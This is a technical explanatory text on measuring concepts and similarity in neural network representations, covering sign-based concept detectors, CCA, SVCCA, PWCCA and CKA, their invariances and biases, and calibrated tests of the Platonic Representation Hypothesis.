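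The method first runs each vocabulary token through the model by itself and records the sign of every activation. For a concept such as countries, it then scores each dimension as (1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|)/2, where p⁺ is the share of country tokens with a positive sign and p⁻ is the share of all other tokens with a positive sign. If 90% of country tokens and 20% of other tokens are positive, the score is 0.85. Dimensions scoring at least 0.75 form the concept's detector, which rates a new token by the fraction of these dimensions that have the expected sign.

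On up to 175 concepts in four language models, the best single dimension scored 0.854 to 0.877 on average. For random sets of tokens of the same size, the 95th percentile was 0.631 to 0.651. The full detectors ranked a token of the concept above another token at least 99.8% of the time. The method can also work without labels, by finding the tokens whose signs agree most with those of a starting token and sorting them into groups. For "France", these tokens include Paris and Spain.

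Rotating the stored activations tests how much the method depends on the model's own axes. The predicted effect differs between parts of the method, and it is easiest to work out for the neighbour search. After a random rotation, each new coordinate of a vector is its dot product with a random direction r. Take two vectors at an angle θ, in radians. Only the part of r in their common plane affects the signs of the two dot products, and that part is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. The directions that give the vectors opposite signs fill two wedges, each of angle θ. The signs therefore differ with probability 2θ/2π = θ/π, and on average the vectors agree in sign on a fraction 1 − θ/π of their coordinates.

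Two vectors at 60 degrees will therefore agree on about 67% of signs, and two perpendicular vectors on 50%. With 2,560 dimensions, as in two of the four models, chance moves these figures by only about one percentage point. Ranking tokens by sign agreement is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by angle, so the neighbour search should still find mostly the same neighbours. This requires subtracting the average activation first, because a large component shared by all tokens would make every angle small. Nalagatla and colleagues already do this in their unlabelled search. Finding Spain near France is thus good evidence that related tokens lie close together, but no evidence for special axes.

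Several of their other results should also survive in a random basis:

- **Prediction from signs alone.** They set all magnitudes in the final activations to 1 and still obtained 56% to 94% of the original top-five next-token accuracy. The cosine between a vector and its signs is the mean absolute value of the coordinates divided by their root mean square. For bell-shaped coordinates, which a random rotation roughly produces, this is √(2/π) = 0.80. Signs therefore preserve much of a vector's direction in almost any basis, as long as one rotates the output weights to match.
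- **Shuffled signs.** Moving the signs to random dimensions reduced this accuracy to 0%. That is a sound destruction check on whether the sign pattern matters, but the shuffle would ruin the vector's direction in any basis.
- **Simple and flexible classifiers.** A small neural network detected concepts no better than logistic regression, a linear classifier. Logistic regression can use any weighted sum of dimensions, so this shows that concepts are linearly separable and not that they follow the axes.
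- **Low shared information.** The signs of two dimensions shared 0.0003 to 0.0036 bits of information on average. Two bell-shaped variables with a correlation of 0.1 share about 0.003 bits through their signs, so random directions could easily give figures in this range.

The single-dimension score, by contrast, should fall after a rotation if training has aligned concepts with individual dimensions, because the rotation mixes each informative dimension with thousands of others. It need not fall to 0.65, because a random direction still partly separates countries from other words, and the method chooses the best of several thousand dimensions. The right comparison is therefore between the original and rotated scores of the same concept, not with the scores of random sets of tokens.

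Nalagatla and colleagues do not report such a rotation. They did test models with random weights, in which at most 11 of the concepts had a dimension scoring 0.75 or more. This shows that the structure comes from training, but training could produce it with or without special axes. Without the rotation, the claim remains untested.

They found similar scores in the value vectors of attention heads, averaging 0.842 to 0.895 across four models. The architecture leaves those axes arbitrary too, since one can rotate a head's value vectors and undo the rotation in its output matrix. The activations inside the feed-forward blocks do have axes that the architecture singles out, but in a direct comparison their scores were within 0.05 of those in the residual stream. These results don't show whether training gives all of these spaces meaningful axes, perhaps through Adam, or whether the score can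 be high without them.

For each of a few random rotations, the control requires one matrix multiplication on activations the method already stores and a rerun of the same scoring code. It should be run with and without subtracting the average activation, because the score also depends on where zero lies. If half of the tokens outside the concept are positive on a dimension, that dimension cannot score above 0.75, however well it separates the concept. The high scores therefore come from dimensions on which most of the vocabulary falls on one side of zero, and a rotation redistributes both these offsets and the concepts across dimensions.

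A clear drop in scores after a random rotation would be direct evidence that single residual dimensions carry concepts better than random directions do. If the scores did not drop, the detectors would be just as accurate and would still need no training. But the description of each dimension as a "binary register" with its own content would lose its support, because the dimensions of a randomly rotated model would work equally well.

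## Comparing layers with SVCCA and CKA

Neurons in separately trained networks correspond only partly, so researchers who want to know whether two networks have learned the same thing usually compare whole layers, using scores that do not depend on the order of the neurons. Each score takes two representation matrices, X and Y, computed on the same n inputs, and returns a number that is normally between 0 and 1. The most widely used are CCA, with its variants, and CKA. CCA is unchanged by any invertible linear map, while CKA is unchanged only by rotations, isotropic scaling and shifts. This difference explains much of why the two often give different results for the same pair of networks.

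### How the scores work

Let X have p₁ neurons and Y have p₂, with p₁ no larger than p₂, and subtract each neuron's mean. The first canonical correlation is the highest that a weighted sum of neurons in X can reach with one in Y:

ρ₁ = max over w and s of corr(Xw, Ys)

The next correlation, ρ₂, is the highest possible between two further sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on up to p₁ correlations. The similarity score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares.

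An equivalent formula shows why CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps. Let the columns of Q_X be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of X, and define Q_Y the same way for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, and the mean of their squares is ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²/p₁. This formula depends on X only through the space its columns span, which an invertible linear map leaves unchanged.

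A drawback of CCA is that it counts a direction carrying almost none of a layer's variance as much as one carrying most of it. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) found that in one layer of 512 neurons, the 25 directions that two training runs shared most strongly were enough for nearly full accuracy, which suggests that most directions hardly matter. Their method therefore applies PCA first, keeps the leading components that explain 99% of the variance, and runs CCA only on those.

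Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the directions but gave them different weights. They had found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off, and they regarded those directions as noise. Let hᵢ be the i-th weighted sum Xwᵢ, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the activations of neuron j. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

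PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

These weights depend on the neurons themselves, so PWCCA loses most of CCA's invariance. Suppose X has two neurons of length 1 that equal h₁ and h₂, with canonical correlations 1 and 0. Both weights are 1 and the score is 0.5. Multiplying the first neuron by 9 changes the weights to 9 and 1 and the score to 0.9, although the canonical correlations don't change. Multiplying both neurons by 9 leaves the score at 0.5.

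CKA does not match directions at all. It starts from the Gram matrix XXᵀ, an n × n table whose entry (i, j) is the inner product between the activations for inputs i and j. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ(YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

A rotation leaves every entry of this table unchanged, since XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. An anisotropic scaling multiplies neuron j by dⱼ. If D is the matrix with these factors on its diagonal, the new table is

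XD²Xᵀ = Σⱼ dⱼ² xⱼxⱼᵀ

Each neuron contributes a table xⱼxⱼᵀ to the whole table, and scaling the neurons by different factors changes how much each contribution counts. The denominator cancels the scaling only when all the factors equal the same number c, because the whole table is then multiplied by c².

For example, a layer with two neurons might have activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) on four inputs. If the second neuron's activations are tripled, the CKA between the original and stretched versions is (1 + 9)/(√2 × √82) ≈ 0.78, while their canonical correlations are all exactly 1.

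Kornblith and colleagues show that CCA and CKA are built from the same quantities. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the principal components of the two layers, each a unit vector with one entry per input, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be their variances. The mean squared canonical correlation is the sum of the squared overlaps (uᵢ · vⱼ)², divided by p₁. CKA multiplies each squared overlap by λᵢμⱼ before summing, then divides by √Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ². CKA is therefore a version of CCA that gives more weight to components with more variance.

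### Why SVCCA is not invariant to scaling

SVCCA doesn't share CCA's invariance, even though its second step is CCA, because its first step, the variance cutoff, depends on scale. For example, if three uncorrelated neurons have variances of 100, 10 and 0.1, the first two hold 99.9% of the variance, so SVCCA drops the third. Dividing the second neuron by 10 and multiplying the third by 10 changes the variances to 100, 0.1 and 10, so SVCCA drops the second neuron instead. When the two versions are compared, CCA finds three correlations of 1. SVCCA compares neurons 1 and 2 with neurons 1 and 3, finds correlations of 1 and 0, and returns their average, 0.5.

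Small differences in code can also change the SVCCA score. Raghu and colleagues describe the 99% threshold in terms of variance, but in their appendix they apply it to the singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. On the three-neuron example, that rule would keep all three neurons in both versions and return a score of 1.

Raghu and colleagues observed the effect in their own results. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron separately, so a layer should have a similarity of 1 with its normalised version. They measured a slightly lower similarity and attributed this to a change in the directions that account for 99% of the variance.

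### When CCA cannot tell layers apart

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity score can't distinguish between some layers with many neurons if it is invariant to every invertible linear map. Suppose X and Y are two layers' activations on n inputs, each layer has at least n neurons, and X and Y both have rank n, meaning that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Then the score gives X and Y the same similarity to every third representation Z.

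The proof constructs a map that turns X into Y:

1. X has n rows and p columns, with p at least n. Add p − n rows that are perpendicular to the existing ones and to each other. The result, X′, is a square invertible matrix. Build Y′ from Y in the same way.
2. Let A be the inverse of X′ multiplied by Y′. A is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y.
4. The score ignores A, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

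Suppose networks X and Y each represent three inputs with three neurons. Network X represents a cat as (1, 0, 0), a dog as (1, 0.1, 0) and a truck as (0, 0, 1), so the cat and dog are close together. Network Y represents them as (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1), so the dog is close to the truck instead. Although the two networks organise the inputs very differently, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (−10, 0, 10) and (0, 0.1, 1) turns X into Y exactly by magnifying the small difference between cat and dog, so no score in this class can tell them apart.

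In CCA, a weighted sum of n or more neurons can reproduce any column of n numbers, so every canonical correlation is 1, even between two matrices of random noise. Subtracting the means lowers the threshold to n − 1 neurons.

Convolutional layers can easily have more neurons than there are inputs. A layer with 96 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 98,304 neurons if each position counts separately, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The problem is smaller when there are fewer neurons than inputs, but it remains. For unrelated random matrices, the mean squared canonical correlation is about p₂/n on average, where p₂ is the number of neurons in the wider layer and n is the number of inputs. A score of 0.3 may therefore not indicate any similarity if the wider layer has 0.3 neurons per input.

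They also argue that the scale of a direction carries information. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a layer's activations changes what the next layer learns. Networks trained from different random starting weights also develop similar large principal components. CCA would give two networks that agreed only in their largest components the same score as two that agreed only in their smallest.

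### The layer-matching check

To compare the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. They left out the final output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine layers would be right 11% of the time.

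They ran the same check on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, which alternate between attention and feed-forward steps. They recorded activations from 75,804 tokens at four points in each sublayer. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

| Score | Convolutional network | Transformer: after normalisation | After per-coordinate scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual addition |
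|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2 | – | – | – | – |
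| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, width 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian CKA, width 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Gaussian CKA, width 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

Linear regression here means the share of one layer's variance explained by a linear fit from the other. Gaussian CKA replaces inner products with a similarity that decreases with distance, and the Gaussian's width is a fraction of the median distance between inputs.

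On the convolutional network, CKA found nearly every match, while the CCA scores did close to chance or worse. Changing the variance cutoff did not fix SVCCA's poor results. But on the Transformers, CCA did well and often beat linear CKA, so the first column does not show that CCA is useless.

Layer width probably accounts for much of this difference. The early layers of the small convolutional network have 16 channels, or 16,384 neurons on a 32 × 32 image, and later layers have 4,096 or fewer. With 50,000 images, a layer of 4,096 neurons would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.33 with random noise as wide as the early layers, but only 0.08 with noise of its own width. Chance therefore raises a later layer's similarity to the early layers more than its similarity to the correct match. In the Transformers all sublayers have the same width, so width doesn't favor any of them.

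The Transformer results also contain an invariance check. Between normalisation and the next measuring point, the network multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Both CCA scores are invariant to this scaling, so their accuracy is identical before and after it. The accuracy of SVCCA and PWCCA changes a little. Linear CKA's accuracy rises from 78.6% to 95.6%, because the learned scales, which CCA discards, differ between attention and feed-forward sublayers in the same way in every copy.

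CKA's near-perfect score on the small convolutional network does not carry over to language models. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, repeated the check on five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Linear CKA was right 69% of the time on GPT-2 small and 61% on GPT-2 medium, and SVCCA 50% and 44%. Their own method, which needs no map between the two spaces, reached 88% and 89%. It builds a dictionary for each layer by adding activations that the existing entries reconstruct badly, then counts the tokens that appear in both dictionaries.

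This check is weaker than an invariance test because no theorem guarantees that layer 5 of one network will resemble layer 5 of another most closely. The expectation is reasonable for identical architectures trained on the same data, and the high accuracy of several scores supports it. But a single miss might reflect a real difference between two training runs.

### What happened to findings based on SVCCA

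CKA can clearly identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights. Early work with SVCCA and related methods had suggested that the middle layers of such networks have little in common, so that low similarity came largely from the scores those methods used. A correct match doesn't mean that two layers are identical, only that they are more similar to each other than to the alternatives.

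Raghu and colleagues also studied the order in which layers learn. They saved a convolutional network and a residual network at many points during training and compared each layer with its own final state. They found a pattern known as bottom-up convergence, in which layers near the input settled first and later layers followed, except for the very top ones.

SVCCA's failure on the layer-matching check does not refute this finding, because the experiment compares a layer with itself in a single training run. Width is also less of a problem, because Raghu and colleagues treat each image position as a separate row in same-layer comparisons, which leaves far more rows than columns. The variance cutoff is a more serious concern, because if training changes the relative scale of a layer's neurons, SVCCA can keep different directions at different times and indicate a change even when the layer's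 linear content has stayed the same.

Several retests avoid the cutoff:

- Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA on recurrent networks trained on two text collections and again found that early layers settled first. Cosine and Euclidean distance gave the same order, though less clearly. In a deeper network, the result changed noticeably when they replaced the weighted mean with a plain one.
- *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) applied CKA to graphs that record which inputs lie in the same subspace. Shallower layers again reached their final state much earlier. Each cut in the learning rate made the deeper layers jump towards theirs.
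- Leask and colleagues reproduced early convergence of the lower layers in the Pythia language models with their dictionary method. They report that Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, had already replicated it on those models with CKA.

The agreement between these measures is persuasive because they have different invariances. Rotating a layer relative to its final state changes the cosine and Euclidean distances but has little or no effect on PWCCA and CKA. An artefact of one invariance would be unlikely to appear in all of them.

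Raghu and colleagues also tested a practical consequence without using a similarity score. They stopped updating the lower layers one after another partway through training, which saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images. This shows that the lower layers can stop training early without harm, but the upper layers may have adapted to whatever the frozen layers produced.

Using PWCCA, Morcos and colleagues found that wide networks trained from different starting weights resemble one another more than narrow ones do. They compared random subsets of 128 channels from the final layer because CCA scores depend on layer size. Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA.

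### Rescaling neurons without changing the network

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested what happens to similarity scores when the network's function provably stays the same. The test uses neural teleportation, which multiplies each hidden neuron by its own random factor, drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, and adjusts the surrounding weights and normalisation steps so that the output does not change.

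Armenta tested three pretrained image classifiers: ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. For each one, Armenta made 50 random rewrites and used 25,000 images to compare the penultimate layer, which feeds the final classifier, before and after each rewrite. The comparison used debiased CKA, which corrects for an upward bias in small samples.

| Comparison | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
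|---|---|---|---|
| Original and rescaled copy, debiased CKA | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| Original and untrained network, debiased CKA | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Original and rescaled copy, Procrustes distance as share of its maximum | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Original and rescaled copy, difference in outputs | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Shuffling the rows, so that the images no longer matched, brought debiased CKA down to 0.0005 or less.

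CKA is not invariant to anisotropic scaling, so the theory predicts a similarity below 1 between a layer and its rescaled copy, and such a value does not imply a bug. The Gram matrices also give a rough idea of how far below 1 it should be. If all neurons were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the CKA would be the mean of dⱼ² divided by the square root of the mean of dⱼ⁴. For factors drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, these means are 4/3 and 16/5, which gives 0.745. Correlations between neurons push the value towards 1, because a pattern spread over many neurons averages out their random factors. The measured values of 0.90 to 0.94 lie between 0.745 and 1.

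A CKA that changed under rotation or a CCA below 1 would have exposed a bug. Armenta did not run CCA on the three classifiers, but algebraically it must be exactly 1 as long as no rescaling factor is zero. The layers have at most 2,048 neurons for 25,000 images, so this value would not be an artefact of having too many neurons. On synthetic features rescaled in the same way, CCA was 1 up to rounding error. SVCCA was 0.97 to 0.99 because the rescaling changed which directions passed its cutoff.

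PWCCA was also 1 on the synthetic features. All canonical correlations between a layer and its rescaled copy are 1, so any weighted average of them is 1 too. Armenta describes PWCCA as invariant to every invertible linear map, but that is true only when a layer is compared with its own rescaled copy. In a comparison with a third network, the rescaling would change the weights and therefore the score, as it did in the example with the factor of 9.

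Armenta excluded one measure, Gromov–Wasserstein distance, because its numerical solver had failed. The measure compares the distances between inputs in each network, and it came out as 0.0 for every rewrite, which is the value for identical representations. If it had been the only measure in the experiment, the failure would have looked like an invariance.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ by 0.1 in CKA, so a gap of that size between two scores is not by itself evidence of a functional difference. The size of the effect depends on the rescaling factors. The range from 0 to 2 is extreme, since the smallest factor among 2,048 neurons will typically be about 0.001. With factors between 0.8 and 1.2, the formula for uncorrelated neurons gives a CKA of 0.975. CKA can still be useful for ranking. Different trained architectures had a debiased CKA of 0.36 to 0.54 with one another,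 so every network was far closer to its own rescaled copy than to any other network.

### More invariance, less power to distinguish

CCA is unaffected by the rescaling but fails to match the layers of a convolutional network. CKA matches those layers almost perfectly, but it changes under the rescaling even though the network still computes the same function. No choice of score avoids this trade-off, because a score that is invariant to a change cannot distinguish networks that differ only by that change.

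Wu and colleagues measured this loss by testing how well different scores separate families of models. Soft matching, which allows little more than reordering the neurons, separated them best. Procrustes distance, which also allows rotations, came next, and linear prediction, which allows any linear map, came last. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) also found that scores with stricter constraints on alignment separate model families better.

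A score can separate model families and still be wrong, however. The test assumes that models of one family should resemble each other more than they resemble models of another, and *Measuring the Measures* acknowledges that different families may sometimes converge. A strict score might also separate families by differences in scale or axes that do not affect what the models compute. Soft matching would also count Armenta's rescaled copies as different networks.

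Kornblith and colleagues propose deciding which transformations of the activations a similarity score should ignore by looking at their effect on training. If the starting weights have no preferred direction, gradient descent produces the same range of outcomes on rotated activations as on the originals, but not on stretched ones. A score should therefore ignore rotations but not stretches, as CKA does.

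This argument is weaker for networks trained with Adam, which is not equivariant to rotation. CKA's invariances also differ from the symmetries of a ReLU network. CKA can change when individual neurons are rescaled in a way that preserves the network's function, but it stays the same under rotations, which generally do not preserve the function.

An analyst worried about rescaling can divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before computing CKA. Armenta's copies would then have a CKA of 1 with their originals, apart from neurons that never vary. But the score would depend on the choice of axes, and a nearly inactive neuron would count as much as a very active one.

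When inputs far outnumber neurons, computing both CCA and CKA is more informative than computing either alone. If CCA is near 1 and CKA is lower, the layers contain the same linear information but scale its parts differently, as in Armenta's copies. If CKA is high and CCA is low, the layers share their largest components but differ in the many small ones. Kornblith and colleagues found this pattern in separately trained networks. In a final pooling layer with 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes.

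## High CKA scores and the claim that networks converge

Linear CKA matched the layers of small convolutional networks so well that it became the usual way to compare networks. Researchers have used it to compare wide networks with deep ones and transformers with convolutional networks, and to ask whether models of images and models of text are becoming alike. They usually treat a high score as evidence that two networks have learned similar things, and a low score as evidence that they have not. Either inference can be wrong even when the code is correct and all of CKA's invariances hold.

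### A few inputs can decide the score

Because linear CKA multiplies matching inner products, large ones count far more than small ones. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what this means when some inputs lie far from the rest. They take a centred representation matrix, leave a subset S of its points in place, and move all the other points by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the shifted copy approaches

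ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean squared length of all points) × √D

Here ρ is the share of points in S, and D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the principal components. D measures how many directions the data effectively occupy. It is 25 if 25 components share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one component has nearly all of it. The limit is usually small because, after a large shift, the inner products in the copy depend almost entirely on which side of the gap each input lies on.

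A single outlying input can make CKA low between nearly identical layers or high between unrelated ones. Suppose a layer's activations for 1,000 inputs have a typical length of 1 and spread evenly over 25 directions. In a copy of the layer, one input moves 24.5 units in a new direction and the other 999 are unchanged. CKA between the layer and its copy is only 0.32, and it approaches 0.005 as the input moves further away. If two layers instead have unrelated activations for 999 inputs, but the remaining input is 24.5 units from the rest in both, their CKA is 0.90.

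Shifts like these need not affect what a network can do. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube in a random direction. The cubes stayed separate and the distances within each cube did not change, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The CKA formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement. Gaussian CKA fell too, except at the narrowest kernel width they tried.

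They repeated the test on the last hidden layer of a convolutional network, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They moved the activations of one class in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered CKA, but only at much larger distances.

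These results are consistent with the theory, because CKA is not invariant to shifting a subset of the points. But they count against a common interpretation of low scores. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, that layer's output does not change, yet CKA can fall close to zero.

A few inputs also appear to have produced misleadingly high scores in published work. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared the layers within very wide or very deep networks and found a large block of later layers that all had high CKA with one another. Davari and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues traced this "block structure" in 2022 to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics. If the same inputs have very long activation vectors in many successive layers, those layers will all score high with one another, however they represent the other inputs. Researchers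 can test for this by removing the inputs with the longest activation vectors and recomputing CKA.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce CKA scores of their choice. They started from a CIFAR-10 network with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its outputs the same while bringing the CKA between its layers to target values. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the scores between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered them. They also made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree. In wide ResNet-34 networks, they removed the block structure almost completely while changing accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. In the network with raised scores, training had moved part of one class far away from the others. The theorem describes this kind of shift, although the training goal did not explicitly include it.

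These experiments are weaker than the rewrite checks with neural teleportation, because networks with similar accuracy can still produce different outputs. They show that accuracy is a poor guide to a network's CKA scores, but not how often those scores are misleading for ordinary networks, which aren't trained toward a CKA target. Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures and plotting the data.

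### Untrained networks can resemble trained ones

Two networks that receive the same inputs can have a high CKA even if one of them is untrained. Davari and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on the same images with random labels, and left a third untrained. In the early layers, the normally trained network had a high CKA with both others. But the three networks had very different filters, and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

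Two linear layers with random weights can have a high CKA if they receive the same inputs. Let A be the table of inputs and F a random weight matrix with d columns. The layer's representation matrix is AF, and its table of inner products is AFFᵀAᵀ. As the layer gets wider, FFᵀ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so this table approaches a multiple of AAᵀ, the inner products of the inputs themselves. The same happens in a second random layer, so the two layers become more similar. When there are many inputs, the CKA between the layers is about d/(d + D), where D is the participation ratio of the inputs. Images vary mostly in a few ways, such as overall brightness, so D can be small. With D = 10 and 90 neurons in each layer, the CKA would be about 0.9.

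The simplest control is to compute the same score with an untrained network. Cui and colleagues (2022) instead use regression to remove the effect of shared input statistics from CKA and RSA, a remedy mentioned in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

### Testing scores against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged similarity scores by how well they track what a network can do. A score should respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) and hardly respond to changes that do not (specificity).

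One test of specificity compared five pairs of BERT base models, which are 12-layer language models, that differed only in their random seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to layer 7 of the other model than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own. Procrustes distance could separate layers only when they were four or five apart.

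To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on the rest to classify sentence sentiment. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between networks trained with different random seeds. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and chance was 50%.

| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
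|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA falls so late because it depends on squared variances. The CKA between a layer and its truncated copy is the square root of a ratio, the sum of squared variances over the remaining components divided by the same sum over all components. Suppose 5 components have a variance of 20 and 95 have a variance of 1. Deleting the 95 small components removes 49% of the variance, but CKA is still √(2,000/2,095) = 0.98. The squared Procrustes distance, which runs from 0 to 2 for layers scaled to the same size, rises to 0.57.

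Ding and colleagues then built benchmarks from these ideas. In each one, they took the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference, measured every other representation's distance from it, and correlated these distances with the differences in accuracy. The table shows some of the rank correlations for language models.

| What varied, and the accuracy measured | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
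|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer; sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components; sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed; unusual test sentences | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Both training seeds; test with numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

They favour Procrustes distance because it was never far behind the best score, but its average advantage was small. On the language tasks it averaged 0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA, and on the image tasks it was almost equal to CKA. No score worked well on the hardest benchmarks, so a small distance does not guarantee that two models will behave alike on unusual inputs.

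### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about similarity between networks is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in training data, training objective, or type of input, such as images and text. The name refers to Plato's view that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

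Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the 10 nearest other images in a vision model's representations, and for its caption, the 10 nearest other captions in a language model's representations. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of images on the first list whose captions are on the second, averaged over all image-caption pairs. If two of the 10 images have captions on the second list, that pair contributes 0.2. The overlap was higher for more capable language models.

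Huh and colleagues did not rely on CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* quotes them as finding with it only "a very weak trend of alignment between models". But CKA does rise with model size in their setting when one takes the best score over all pairs of layers. Later work has used global scores like this as evidence of convergence. Gröger and colleagues tested both kinds of score against chance with row shuffling, which here pairs each image with a random caption.

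### Chance similarity grows with width and depth

Even two unrelated layers have a CKA above 0 on average, because CKA adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other, and squares cannot cancel out. Gröger and colleagues show that for independent neurons with a variance of 1, this sum averages d₁d₂/(n − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the widths of the layers and n is the number of inputs. CKA then divides the sum by the sizes of the two layers' own covariance matrices, which leaves a chance level that grows with width divided by the number of inputs.

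Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all row shufflings:

average CKA = √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the two layers, so chance similarity depends on the effective number of dimensions, not directly on width. For noise with equal variance in all d neurons and n inputs, D is about nd/(n + d), and the average CKA between two such layers is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for layers of 192 neurons and 0.89 for layers of 8,192. Real layers have fewer effective dimensions than noise, so their chance levels are lower, but they still differ between models.

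Width also inflates scores when layers really are similar. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of layers with a shared signal and a true CKA below 1. They prove that, with the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, so a true value of 0.25 can appear as nearly 1.

The chance level for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is 0.0098 for both narrow and wide models.

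Depth adds another bias. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they compute the score for every pair and report the highest. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Even if every pair had the same chance level, the highest of 2,304 scores would tend to exceed the highest of 288. Gröger and colleagues show that the average maximum is at most μ + Cσ√(log M) for M pairs, where μ is the chance level, σ describes the spread and C is a constant. In real networks, the chance level also varies between layers, so comparing more pairs makes it more likely that one has a high chance level.

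### How the calibrated score works

The calibration applies the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, to shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this K times. Gröger and colleagues used between 200 and 500 shuffles.
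4. Sort T together with the K shuffled scores, and take the value at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
5. The calibrated score is (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

A perfect score of 1 stays at 1, and a score no higher than chance becomes 0. Using the same order for all layers preserves the relations between layers within a model, which affect how high the maximum can get by chance. Gröger and colleagues confirmed on simulated networks that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not remove the depth bias.

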